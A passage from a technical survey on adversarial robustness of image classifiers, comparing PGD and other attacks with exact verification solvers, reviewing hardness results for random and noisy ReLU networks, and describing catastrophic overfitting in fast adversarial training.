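| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| FGSM | 44.4% | 31.8% |

DeepFool, which repeatedly moves towards the nearest boundary of an affine approximation to the network, was the best single attack on CIFAR-10 but one of the weaker ones on MNIST. PGD had up to 5,000 steps at each radius it tried, far more than is usually practical in adversarial training. With settings that required less computation, PGD's error rose to 16.2% on MNIST and 20.2% on CIFAR-10. The 2% to 5% figure therefore applies to a careful evaluation with several attacks, rather than to the single short attack used in training.

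### Adversarial examples missed at a fixed radius

Adversarial training uses a fixed radius, so a more direct test is to count the images on which PGD misses an existing adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues published such counts in 2019 for the 10,000 MNIST test images. They trained one convolutional architecture with 4,804 ReLUs separately for each of four radii by minimizing a certified bound. For every image, their solver determined whether an adversarial example existed within the radius.

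| Radius | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact worst-case error | Vulnerable images that PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, because they need no attack. At radius 0.4, for example, 22.85% of the test images are classified correctly but have an adversarial example. PGD found one for 13.09% of the test images and missed the other 9.76%, which is 43% of the vulnerable images. PGD looks better when only the error rates are compared (39% under PGD and 49% in the worst case), because both rates include the images that were already misclassified.

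Attacks fail most often when the nearest adversarial example lies near the edge of the threat set. Tjeng and colleagues grouped the vulnerable images by minimum distortion and ran PGD from one random start on each. PGD almost always succeeded when the minimum distortion was small, but its success rate dropped sharply as the distortion approached the radius. Their explanation is that when the nearest adversarial example lies just inside the ball, PGD is likely to reach an adversarial example from only a small set of starting points. They also point out that someone could train a network so that many of its adversarial examples lie just inside the radius, which would make it look robust to PGD when it isn't.

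This also explains how an attack can have a small average error in distance and still miss many images. Suppose an attack always overestimates the distance by 11%, which was PGD's average error on MNIST in the study by Marro and Lombardi. At radius 0.3, it fails on every image whose true minimum distortion lies between 0.27 and 0.3. It could therefore miss 2% of the vulnerable images or 40%, depending on how many are in that range.

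Even at the same minimum distortion, PGD did worse on networks trained for larger radii, so the radius can't explain all the misses. The networks themselves had also become harder to attack.

The results most relevant to adversarial training come from the study's two PGD-trained networks. One had two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs and was trained against perturbations of radius 0.15. At the smaller radius of 0.1, its error was 4.02% without an attack, 9.03% under PGD and exactly 9.74% in the worst case, so PGD missed 12% of the images that were correctly classified but vulnerable.

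The other network had the same convolutional architecture as the networks in the table. PGD gave an error of 4.10%, and the solver could only place the true error between 4.21% and 7.21%. Since the network misclassified 0.96% of the images without an attack, PGD missed at least 3% of the vulnerable images and perhaps as many as half.

The results on CIFAR-10 are similar, though only for networks trained with certified bounds. At radius $2/255$, PGD gave an error of 48.23%, while the true error was between 49.84% and 50.20%. PGD missed between 15% and 18% of the vulnerable images. At radius $8/255$, it missed between 18% and 23% on a residual network with 107,496 ReLUs. That network misclassified 73% of images without an attack, so these percentages are based on fewer than 5% of the test images.

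### Which cases the solvers could finish

An attack can be compared with the exact answer only in cases where the solver finishes, and those cases may not be typical. On the ordinary network of Carlini and colleagues, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the 38 finished cases and 0.063 over all 90. The 52 unfinished cases must have averaged about 0.078, nearly twice the average for the finished ones. The 12% error on that network was therefore measured on cases with unusually close adversarial examples.

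Reluplex often improved on the attack before timing out. If its best result is used for each unfinished case, the average improvement over all 90 cases is 6.0%. This is a lower limit, since a longer search could have found closer examples. The factor of 4.2 for PGD training likewise comes from only 35 of the 90 cases.

Marro and Lombardi excluded the images for which MIPVerify didn't reach the exact minimum within its time limit. On average these were 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, but the share varied widely. The table gives the pool's average error, with the share of unsolved images in brackets.

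| Dataset and architecture | Parameters | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 79,510 | 1.5% (5%) | 2.5% (0.4%) |
| MNIST B | 2,674 | 3.4% (25%) | 4.3% (14%) |
| MNIST C | 3,098 | 4.5% (14%) | 8.8% (3%) |
| CIFAR-10 A | 18,234 | 1.6% (19%) | 4.4% (18%) |
| CIFAR-10 B | 11,330 | 1.4% (44%) | 3.2% (41%) |
| CIFAR-10 C | 1,922 | 2.1% (0%) | 3.1% (0%) |

For all six architectures, the pool did worse on the PGD-trained network than on the ordinary one.

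Dropping the unsolved images may make the attacks look better than they are. To save time, Marro and Lombardi gave MIPVerify the distance found by the pool so that it could ignore everything much further away. The worse the attack did, the larger the region the solver had to search, so the images with the largest attack errors may be the ones that timed out. If the pool's error on the missing 12% of MNIST images were 20%, for instance, the overall average would be about 6% instead of 4.1%.

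Selection can't explain the low errors in the last row, 2.1% and 3.1%, because the solver finished every image. But those networks had fewer than 2,000 parameters and classified less than half of the test images correctly.

The choice of networks also matters. Marro and Lombardi spent about four months looking for architectures and training settings that balanced accuracy against the solver's ability to finish. Most of the networks that Tjeng and colleagues tested were trained against certified bounds. This tends to leave fewer unstable ReLUs, and so fewer bends in the margin, which might help gradient attacks as well as solvers. Yet the largest share of misses, 43%, comes from one of these networks, so it is unclear whether choosing solvable networks makes attacks look better or worse.

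Exactness also depends on the software. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced the commercial optimizer in MIPVerify with the free program GLPK, they could only determine that the first network in their table had an error between 3.50% and 7.30% at radius 0.1. They already had a higher lower bound of 4.11% from PGD. An exact method with a time limit can therefore find fewer adversarial examples than a heuristic one.

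None of the three studies reports how far the attack's loss fell below the maximum loss, which is the quantity in the adversarial training objective. Two measured distances and the third counted errors. An attack can get the distance and the error count right and still underestimate the maximum loss. For example, it can find an adversarial example that the network gets only slightly wrong when another one in the threat set has a much higher loss.

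### Exact solvers in 2025 and 2026

Solvers have since scaled to much larger networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven tools that competed on equal-cost hardware. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound but replaces most of the linear programs with linear bounds that take less computation and run on a graphics processor. In the main track it settled 2,575 problems, 1,082 with a counterexample and 1,493 with a proof. The runner-up, NeuralSAT, settled 2,437.

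The problems included image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, up to about 48 times as many as the largest network in Marro and Lombardi's study. The time limit for these classifiers was 100 seconds per image, compared with up to two hours in that study.

The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed these image benchmarks, filtered the images beforehand, so these results don't show how often PGD fails on ordinary images. For the classifiers with millions of parameters, the team removed images that a simple bound could certify. About 18% of the CIFAR-100 images they kept had adversarial examples, and they included these images to catch tools that give false proofs. For a set of small vision transformers, they also removed every image on which PGD succeeded within 1,000 restarts of 100 steps.

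Two of the benchmarks have known answers. One encodes 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable 3SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables, as networks with a single hidden layer, much as the hardness proofs do. The other, SoundnessBench, contains adversarial examples that its designers planted and made hard for PGD to find. Any tool that reports robustness for a case with a planted example is wrong. Because the examples are planted, SoundnessBench doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such cases.

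The most recent competition took place in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3,373 problems in the main track and 13 tools. α,β-CROWN again came first. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. A deliberately simple baseline, which runs PGD and then tries to certify the image without branching, came ninth, behind several tools that use branch and bound.

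The largest network in both competitions was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty, however, because some of the problems for this network let the attacker change only a single pixel.

Even a solver's exact answer usually assumes arithmetic without rounding. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that fooled a network on one machine but not on another because of rounding. In 2026 the organizers decided that a counterexample that works only within a small tolerance no longer refutes another tool's proof.

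*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives a more extreme example, in which networks were deliberately altered to behave differently at different numerical precisions. One version classified 98.11% of MNIST test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. The leading verifiers tested on such networks did not cover every way the networks could run in practice. Because the alterations were deliberate, the result doesn't suggest that rounding had much effect on the measured gaps.

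Solvers still cannot fully verify most networks in use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a large gap between the networks that solvers can fully verify and those that people deploy, except in areas such as avionics, where engineers keep networks small on purpose. For a larger network, researchers can compare the attack only with a certificate, and a wide difference between the two could come from a weak attack, a loose certificate, or both.

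Better certificates can help show whether a gap comes from the attack or the certificate. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) compared PGD with several certified bounds for $\ell_2$ perturbations on three networks of different sizes. On the largest, a CIFAR-10 classifier, a standard bound was extremely loose, while a new bound that uses ideas from semidefinite programming came much closer to PGD's result. Much of the original gap was therefore due to the certificate, but the remaining gap could still be due to PGD.

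*E-Globe* (2026) searches for bad perturbations while tightening the certificate, and stops when it has a counterexample, a proof of robustness, or an interval for the worst margin that is narrower than a chosen width. It ran much faster than exact verification but left slightly more cases undecided. The interval bounds how far an attack can have fallen short of the worst case, even when the solver can't find the exact optimum.

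## Are random or noisy networks easier than the worst case?

Every hard network so far encodes a graph or a formula in its weights. If such structure is rare or fragile, networks that nobody designed could still be easy to attack. There are two standard ways to study this. In average-case analysis, all the weights are random, and an algorithm only has to do well on most draws. In smoothed analysis, an adversary chooses the weights, and every weight then receives a little random noise. For every choice of weights, the algorithm has to be fast on average over the noise. Spielman and Teng used smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method for linear programs is fast in practice, even though it takes exponential time on some inputs.

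One gradient step usually finds an adversarial example on a random network, but exact attacks remain hard on worst-case networks with a little added noise.

### Why one gradient step is enough

Take a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $k$ ReLUs,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} a_\ell\, \mathrm{ReLU}(w_\ell \cdot x),$$

whose answer is the sign of $f(x)$. Each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The entries of $w_\ell$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/d$, so each weight vector has length about 1. The input has length $\sqrt d$, which makes its coordinates about 1 in size.

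Each $w_\ell \cdot x$ is then a standard normal variable, and the square of its ReLU averages $1/2$. Because the signs $a_\ell$ are random, the $k$ terms mostly cancel, and $f(x)$ has variance $1/2$. Its typical size is about 0.7, however many inputs or ReLUs there are.

The gradient at $x$ is the sum of $a_\ell w_\ell$ over the active ReLUs, divided by $\sqrt k$. About half the ReLUs are active and the cross terms cancel on average, so the gradient's squared length is about $1/2$.

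If $f$ were affine around $x$, the distance to the nearest sign change would be $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. This ratio behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable, so it is below 2 for 95% of random networks. A step of length 2 is 7% of the length of a 784-pixel input, which is 28, and 0.5% of the length of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which is 388.

The argument also requires $f$ to be nearly affine over such a step. A ReLU switches between $x$ and $x + \delta$ only if $w_\ell \cdot \delta$ is larger in magnitude than $w_\ell \cdot x$. Here $w_\ell \cdot x$ is of order 1, while $w_\ell \cdot \delta$ is of order $\|\delta\|/\sqrt d$. With 784 inputs, a fixed step of length 1 perpendicular to $x$ switches about 1.1% of the ReLUs, and the gradient changes little. But the attacker's step depends on the weights, so Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single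 gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, bounded the change in the gradient for all perturbations in a ball at once. They found that the change is small compared with the gradient as long as $\|\delta\|$ is well below $\sqrt d$. A single step of order 1 along the gradient, in the right direction, then flips the sign of $f$ with high probability.

The direction doesn't have to depend on the input. Bubeck and colleagues note that a step along $\sum_\ell a_\ell w_\ell$ works for ReLU networks too. A quick calculation shows that this step needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as one along the gradient.

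### From shrinking layers to any width

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) gave the first result of this kind. Its networks can have several hidden layers, but each layer must be much narrower than the one before. Daniely and Schacham showed only that the gradient never becomes short along the attacker's path, not that the network is nearly affine. A random matrix that reduces the dimension this much can still produce every output direction after losing a large share of its columns, so the gradient doesn't become short even when many ReLUs are off. Many small gradient steps then flip the sign of the output. Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the restriction on the widths was unnecessary.

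Bubeck and colleagues removed it for most networks with one hidden layer. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the single-step attack to any fixed number of layers. Montanari and Wu (2022) dropped the upper limit on the width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Which ReLUs are on at $x$ depends on the first weight matrix $W$ only through $Wx$. The part of $W$ that acts on directions perpendicular to $x$ is independent of $Wx$, so it is still a fresh Gaussian matrix given $Wx$. Montanari and Wu could therefore compute the output at the end of the gradient step directly, without having to control the whole ball.

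| Result | Hidden layers | Widths | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Any fixed number | Each a vanishing fraction of the one before | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues, for ReLU | One | Roughly $d \log^2 d$ to $e^{d^{0.24}}$ | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Any fixed number | Narrowest at least a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | One or several | Growing without bound, at any rate | One step |

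All four results concern a fixed input and $\ell_2$ perturbations of about $\|x\|/\sqrt d$, give or take factors that grow slowly. (Daniely and Schacham state their theorem for a last hidden layer of any growing width, but their proof uses a width that grows faster than $\ln d$.)

Taken literally, some of these conditions exclude every practical network. For 784 inputs, if we ignore the unspecified constants, the width would have to be at least $d \log^2 d$, about 35,000, and at most $e^{d^{0.24}}$, about 140. But the attack works on much smaller networks than the conditions require. In experiments by Bubeck and colleagues, a gradient step changed the sign of the output for all 10,000 samples once $d$ and $k$ exceeded 50. The conditions therefore reflect the method of proof more than how the networks behave.

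Some limit on depth is necessary, however. Bartlett and colleagues showed that random networks whose depth grows as a suitable power of $d$ have a constant probability of computing a nearly constant function, which has no adversarial examples. How vulnerability declines between fixed and very large depth is an open question.

### Weights that have barely moved

A network with random weights is untrained, so its answers are meaningless. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extended the single-step attack to trained networks whose weights stay close to their starting values. Theorists call this lazy training, one of the few settings in which they can prove that gradient descent learns well.

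The network has one hidden layer of $m$ ReLUs. Each ReLU's weight vector starts with length about $\sqrt d$ and may move by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$ for some constant $C_0$. With $d = 784$ inputs, $m = 10{,}000$ ReLUs and $C_0 = 1$, the length is about 28 and the allowed movement is 0.01. For any fixed input of length 1, with high probability, one gradient step of length about $1/\sqrt d$ flips the answer for all such weights simultaneously, whichever training algorithm chose them. So every network in this set is wrong on at least 90% of inputs under attack.

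Adversarial training therefore can't make the network robust if the weights stay in this set. An adversarially trained network that resists attacks must have weights outside the set or violate another of the theorem's conditions. Wang and colleagues found in experiments that accuracy under attack rose as they let the weights move further.

Those other conditions are hard to meet, because the width has to be between $d^{2.4}$ and $e^{d^{0.24}}$, again up to constants. For 784 inputs, the lower limit is nearly 9 million and the upper limit is 140. The lower limit stays above the upper limit until there are about 3 million inputs.

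Ordinary training beyond the lazy setting doesn't seem to remove the vulnerability either. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 100 ReLUs per hidden layer to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with the images scaled to length 28. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units of the original. This suggests that small adversarial perturbations are easy to find on such networks, but the experiment didn't compare them with the worst-case ones.

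### How close the step comes to the worst perturbation

The theorems above also guarantee only that the sign changes, so the worst perturbation could in principle be much worse than the one the step finds.

For random networks with one hidden layer, the bound on the gradient fills this gap when the radius is small. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient at $x$, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most $\rho$ anywhere within radius $R$. Then every $\delta$ in the ball satisfies

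$$\big|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)\cdot\delta\big| \;\le\; R\rho.$$

No perturbation can raise the output by more than $R(g + \rho)$, and a gradient step of length $R$ raises it by at least $R(g - \rho)$. Bubeck and colleagues proved that $\rho$ tends to zero while $g$ doesn't, if $R$ is well below $\sqrt d$ and the width satisfies their conditions. The step therefore achieves almost all of the possible increase.

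The same reasoning covers FGSM on an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Every perturbation in that ball has $\ell_2$ length at most $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, so the error is at most $\varepsilon\rho\sqrt d$. The gradient's entries are close to Gaussian, so FGSM gains about $0.8\,\varepsilon g\sqrt d$, which is much larger than the error once $\rho$ is small. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of inputs grows, FGSM is nearly optimal in the limit. (The proof by Montanari and Wu gives no such guarantee, because it leaves other directions uncontrolled.)

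Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, proved a weaker bound that holds at every radius and for deep networks. They compared the slope at a typical point with the steepest slope anywhere, which is the Lipschitz constant. For random networks without biases, with $L$ hidden layers and width at least of order $dL^6 \ln(eL)$, the two differ under the $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms by at most a constant times

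$$\sqrt{\ln(eL)}.$$

For 100 layers, this factor is 2.4. Since the steepest slope limits the effect of every perturbation, the effect of the worst one is at most this factor times the constant times what the gradient at $x$ predicts. With biases, the upper bound of Dirksen and colleagues is looser by a factor that grows with the square root of the depth and the logarithm of the width. For worst-case networks with two or more hidden layers, approximating the steepest slope within any ratio is NP-hard.

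The $\ell_1$ norm is different because the slope at a typical point is of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$, while the steepest slope is at least of order $\sqrt d$. The gradient at the clean input therefore does not usefully limit how much an $\ell_1$ attacker could gain further away.

### Maximizing over the whole sphere

Once the perturbation is about as long as the input, the network is no longer nearly affine, and maximizing a random network becomes a hard problem of its own. Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, studied a problem that we can read as maximizing a random network with one hidden layer over the unit sphere:

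$$\max_{\|x\|_2 = 1} \; \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} h(w_i \cdot x).$$

The vectors $w_i$ are Gaussian, $h$ is the activation function, and the number of hidden units $n$ grows in proportion to the number of inputs. All output weights are equal, which is more restrictive than the random signs above. The function $h$ must also be bounded above. This excludes $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ but allows $-\mathrm{ReLU}(c - t)$, for which the network's maximum output is zero exactly when some $x$ makes every $w_i \cdot x$ at least $c$.

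Their algorithm repeatedly multiplies by the weight matrix and its transpose, applies nonlinear functions in between, and builds up $x$ in small increments. They derived a formula for the value it reaches. Under one condition, this value equals the true maximum predicted by the replica method, a calculation from physics that nobody has proved correct for this problem in general.

The condition is the absence of an overlap gap. *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025) defines an overlap gap as the property that any two nearly optimal solutions are either close together or far apart, never in between. When a stronger form holds, which compares solutions of several related networks, every algorithm whose output changes only gradually with the weights fails. As one random network's weights change step by step into those of an unrelated network, the algorithm's solution gradually moves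 far from the original solution. At some point its distance from the original must fall in the forbidden range, so the solutions along the way can't all be nearly optimal.

*Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026) uses this idea to prove that the same type of maximization is hard for Lipschitz algorithms, whose output changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights.

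Spin glasses, which physicists introduced as models of disordered magnets, show how much such a barrier can cost. Bubeck and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide random network becomes a spherical $p$-spin glass if its activation is a Hermite polynomial of degree $p$. In the usual units, Sellke (2025), in *Tight Low Degree Hardness for Optimizing Pure Spherical Spin Glasses*, proved that for $p \ge 3$ no algorithm that computes its answer with polynomials of constant degree can exceed

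$$2\sqrt{\frac{p-1}{p}}.$$

Huang and Sellke had earlier proved the same limit for Lipschitz algorithms, including gradient descent run for a short time. For $p = 3$, the limit is 1.633 and a known formula gives a maximum of about 1.657, so these algorithms fall at least 1.4% short of the maximum. For $p = 10$, the limit is 1.897 and the maximum is about 2.135, so the shortfall is at least 11%.

So random weights don't make maximization easy at every radius. But these barriers apply to the whole sphere, and an attacker who must keep the change imperceptible works in a small ball, where the gradient step is nearly optimal. The barriers also apply only to restricted classes of algorithms. Sellke considers it likely that no polynomial-time algorithm does better on such problems, but this is unproven.

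### Collisions in a random layer

The activation function can also affect whether a search on a random network is hard. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same output, so a collision finder looks for an input change that has no effect on the output, rather than a large effect.

Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues (2025), in *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?*, studied a single layer that takes $n$ inputs of $\pm1$, multiplies them by a Gaussian matrix and turns each of the $m$ results into $+1$ or $-1$. Their activation is a square wave, which keeps alternating between the two values as its argument grows. When $m/n$ is large enough, the collisions between clearly different inputs have an overlap gap. The message-passing algorithms in their experiments stopped working at an even lower ratio. (In the same model, *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square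 Wave Perceptron* (2025) studies the related problem of finding an input with a prescribed output.)

A follow-up paper, *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026), proves that one case is easy and another is hard for online algorithms. These algorithms fix the input's coordinates one after another as they read the matrix column by column.

If the activation is constant above some value $\kappa$, with $\kappa$ well below $\sqrt{n/m}$, collisions are easy to find when $m/n$ is small. The algorithm gives two inputs opposite signs on an initial block of coordinates, so that they differ. It then gives both inputs the same signs on the remaining coordinates, chosen so that every pre-activation is above $\kappa$. The activation is constant there, so the outputs agree.

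This also gives two inputs that a layer of ReLUs maps to the same output at these ratios. With $\kappa = 0$, the algorithm makes every result non-negative for both inputs. Reversing all the signs in both inputs makes every result zero or negative, so the ReLUs map both inputs to zero.

In the hard case, each output has its own activation that changes sign at random places between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is well above $\sqrt{n/m}$ and there are enough sign changes, any online algorithm's probability of finding a collision between clearly different inputs shrinks exponentially in $m$. The proof doesn't cover message-passing, spectral or lattice-based algorithms, among others.

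A hidden layer of ReLUs has no such oscillations, so the hard case is weak evidence about attacks on ReLU networks. But it does show that a search can be hard even when nobody designed the weights.

### Noise on a worst-case network

The hard networks don't depend on exact weights, so a little noise in each weight need not destroy the encoded problem. Soltanalian showed this with a network that encodes a 3SAT formula with $m$ clauses.

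The inputs lie in $[0,1]^n$, one for each variable, and a negated variable again counts as $1 - x_i$. Each clause with literals $q_1, q_2, q_3$ uses four ReLUs and contributes

$$\frac23 \sum_{j=1}^{3} \mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_j - \tfrac12\big) \;-\; \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{q_1+q_2+q_3}{3} - \frac13\Big)$$

to the output. At a corner of the box, a clause with $t$ true literals gets $t/3$ from the sum. If $t$ is at least 1, the last ReLU subtracts $(t-1)/3$, which leaves $1/3$. If $t$ is 0, everything is 0. A corner that leaves $u$ clauses unsatisfied therefore gives an output of $(m-u)/3$.

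Fractional inputs can't do better. Let $D$ be the sum of the distances from the clause's three literals to the nearest whole number. Since $\frac23\mathrm{ReLU}(q - \frac12)$ equals a third of $q$ minus a third of its distance to the nearest whole number, the clause's contribution is

$$\min\Big(\frac{q_1+q_2+q_3}{3},\; \frac13\Big) - \frac{D}{3}.$$

Rounding every input to 0 or 1 never lowers the output. If a clause is true after rounding, it contributed at most $1/3$ before. If it is false, every literal was at most $1/2$, so $q_1 + q_2 + q_3 = D$ and the clause contributed at most 0. The maximum over the box is therefore exactly $(m-u)/3$, where $u$ is now the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves unsatisfied. At the centre of the box, where the original Reluplex reduction fails, the output is $-m/6$.

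A network like this isn't automatically robust to noise, because the maximum changes by only $1/3$ if a formula is one clause short of satisfiable, while the total effect of noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian therefore started from Håstad's theorem that it is NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses unsatisfied. The maximum is then either $20m/60$ or at most $18m/60$. A threshold of $19m/60$ leaves a margin of at least $m/60$ on each side, which grows as fast as the network.

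The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma = 2^{-11}$, about 0.0005, on every weight and bias. To bound its effect, Soltanalian calculated how much the output can move, at any point of the box, when one parameter changes by a given amount. The factor is at most 2 for each weight or bias in the hidden layer and smaller for the output weights. All these factors together add up to at most $23m$. A Gaussian number has average size $0.8\sigma$, so the average of the total effect is at most

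$$23m \cdot 0.8 \cdot 2^{-11} \approx 0.009\,m,$$

compared with a margin of $m/60 \approx 0.0167\,m$. Random fluctuations around this average grow only like $\sqrt m$. The answer of the noisy network is therefore the same as that of the original with probability at least $1 - e^{-m/8}$. For 64 clauses, the smallest case in the proof, this is already more than 99.96%.

Suppose an exact algorithm handled noisy networks in polynomial time on average, whatever the original network. We could then solve Håstad's problem by building the network, adding simulated noise, and running the algorithm for up to 100 times its expected running time. The result could be wrong if the noise changed the answer, time ran out, or the simulated noise wasn't perfectly Gaussian, but the probabilities of these failures add up to little more than 2%. Every problem in NP would therefore have a fast randomized algorithm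 with a small chance of error. This would mean that NP is contained in BPP, which most specialists consider very unlikely.

For large formulas, the noisy network's maximum output is almost always above $19.4m/60$ if the formula is satisfiable and below $18.6m/60$ if it isn't. Because of this gap, the same argument also shows that no polynomial-time attack can guarantee an output within 3% of the maximum on most noisy copies of every network, unless NP is contained in BPP.

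Soltanalian's experiments show why the large gap matters. Soltanalian combined up to 128 copies of a small formula and measured how much noise the bound could tolerate. When every copy contained a contradiction, the tolerated noise stayed at about 0.0011 regardless of the number of copies. When only one copy contained a contradiction, the tolerated noise fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 as copies were added. So noise can overwhelm some hard instances, including those whose two cases differ by a fixed amount, such as 55 and 54 in the clique network.

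The noise level of $2^{-11}$ is also conservative. In an experiment with noise of 0.042, about 86 times that level, the noise left the answer unchanged in 69.5% of trials with one copy and 99.1% with 128 copies. At 0.063, the noise systematically shifted the maximum in one direction, and adding copies no longer brought the rate close to 100%.

The original network is still a worst-case choice, so the theorem doesn't predict how hard the problem is for trained networks. The noise also affects only existing connections, so it preserves the pattern of connections, which encodes the formula. The theorem doesn't cover noise that also creates all the missing connections. Each ReLU in the construction has at most three inputs, but if noise of the same fixed size added those connections, the total noise entering each ReLU would grow with the number of inputs and eventually obscure the formula.

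## How does adversarial training change the difficulty of its own attack?

Adversarial training lowers the loss only at the perturbations its attack returns, so it can succeed either by making the network robust or by making the attack fail. It can also produce networks on which the attack works unusually well. Trained networks are therefore a biased sample of the networks an attack could face.

An invented example with a single ReLU shows how the attack can fail. Let the perturbation $\delta$ range from $-1$ to $1$, and let the margin be

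$$m(\delta) = -1 + s\,\delta - c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\delta - \tfrac12).$$

With $s = 4$ and $c = 0$, the margin is affine, and FGSM steps to $\delta = 1$ and finds the true maximum, a margin of 3 and a loss of 3.05. Lowering $s$ to 0 makes the classifier robust, with a margin of $-1$ everywhere and a loss of 0.31. Keeping $s = 4$ and raising $c$ to 12 leaves the slope at $\delta = 0$ unchanged, so FGSM still steps to $\delta = 1$, where the margin is $-3$ and the loss is only 0.05. But at $\delta = 1/2$ the margin is 1 and the loss is 1.31. This network is vulnerable, yet it looks better than the robust one when judged by FGSM loss. Ten steps of size 0.1 would reveal the vulnerability, because they climb to the peak and stay near it.

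### Catastrophic overfitting

Something similar happens in real training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) tried to save time by training with a single gradient step instead of multi-step PGD. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers at radius $8/255$ and tested them with 50-step PGD and 10 restarts.

| Training attack | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (min) |
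|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from zero | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 |
| Same, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| Same, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues named the failure in the first and fourth rows "catastrophic overfitting". The network first becomes fairly robust, then suddenly loses its robustness to multi-step attacks while still resisting the single-step attack used in training.

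*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports one such run. Around epoch 23 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), accuracy under PGD fell abruptly from 40.1% to zero, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, single-step FGSM had been a good substitute for PGD, and the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM.

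They traced the change to the shape of the loss. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the threat set. It equals 1 if the loss is affine over the threat set and is close to 0 if the gradients are nearly perpendicular. During the collapse, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the clean image no longer indicated how the loss changes elsewhere in the threat set.

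The same collapse occurred in a network with one layer of four filters, which are small grids of weights that the network applies across the image. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise. Most of its ReLUs were off on a clean image, but slight noise switched nearly half of them on. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify responsible filters in deep networks, but they proved that wide one-layer networks with random weights have an alignment of at least 0.5, which helps explain why a single step works early in training.

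After the collapse, FGSM can make images easier to classify. In the lecture *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, Cevher (2023) reports an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 classifier with final accuracies of 75.4% on clean images, 94.2% on FGSM-perturbed images and 0.0% under Auto-PGD. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the effect to a backdoor, with the perturbation as the trigger. The comparison is plausible because FGSM uses the correct label to compute the perturbation, so the perturbation can reveal the label.

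*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse, with weights saved every 25 batches (a batch is the group of images behind one weight update). The collapse took 75 batches. About 200 to 300 batches earlier, the training attack's direction had begun to diverge from PGD's. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A three-step attack that moved each pixel by at most $6/255$ did not reveal the problem, and accuracy under it appeared to rise to 86%.

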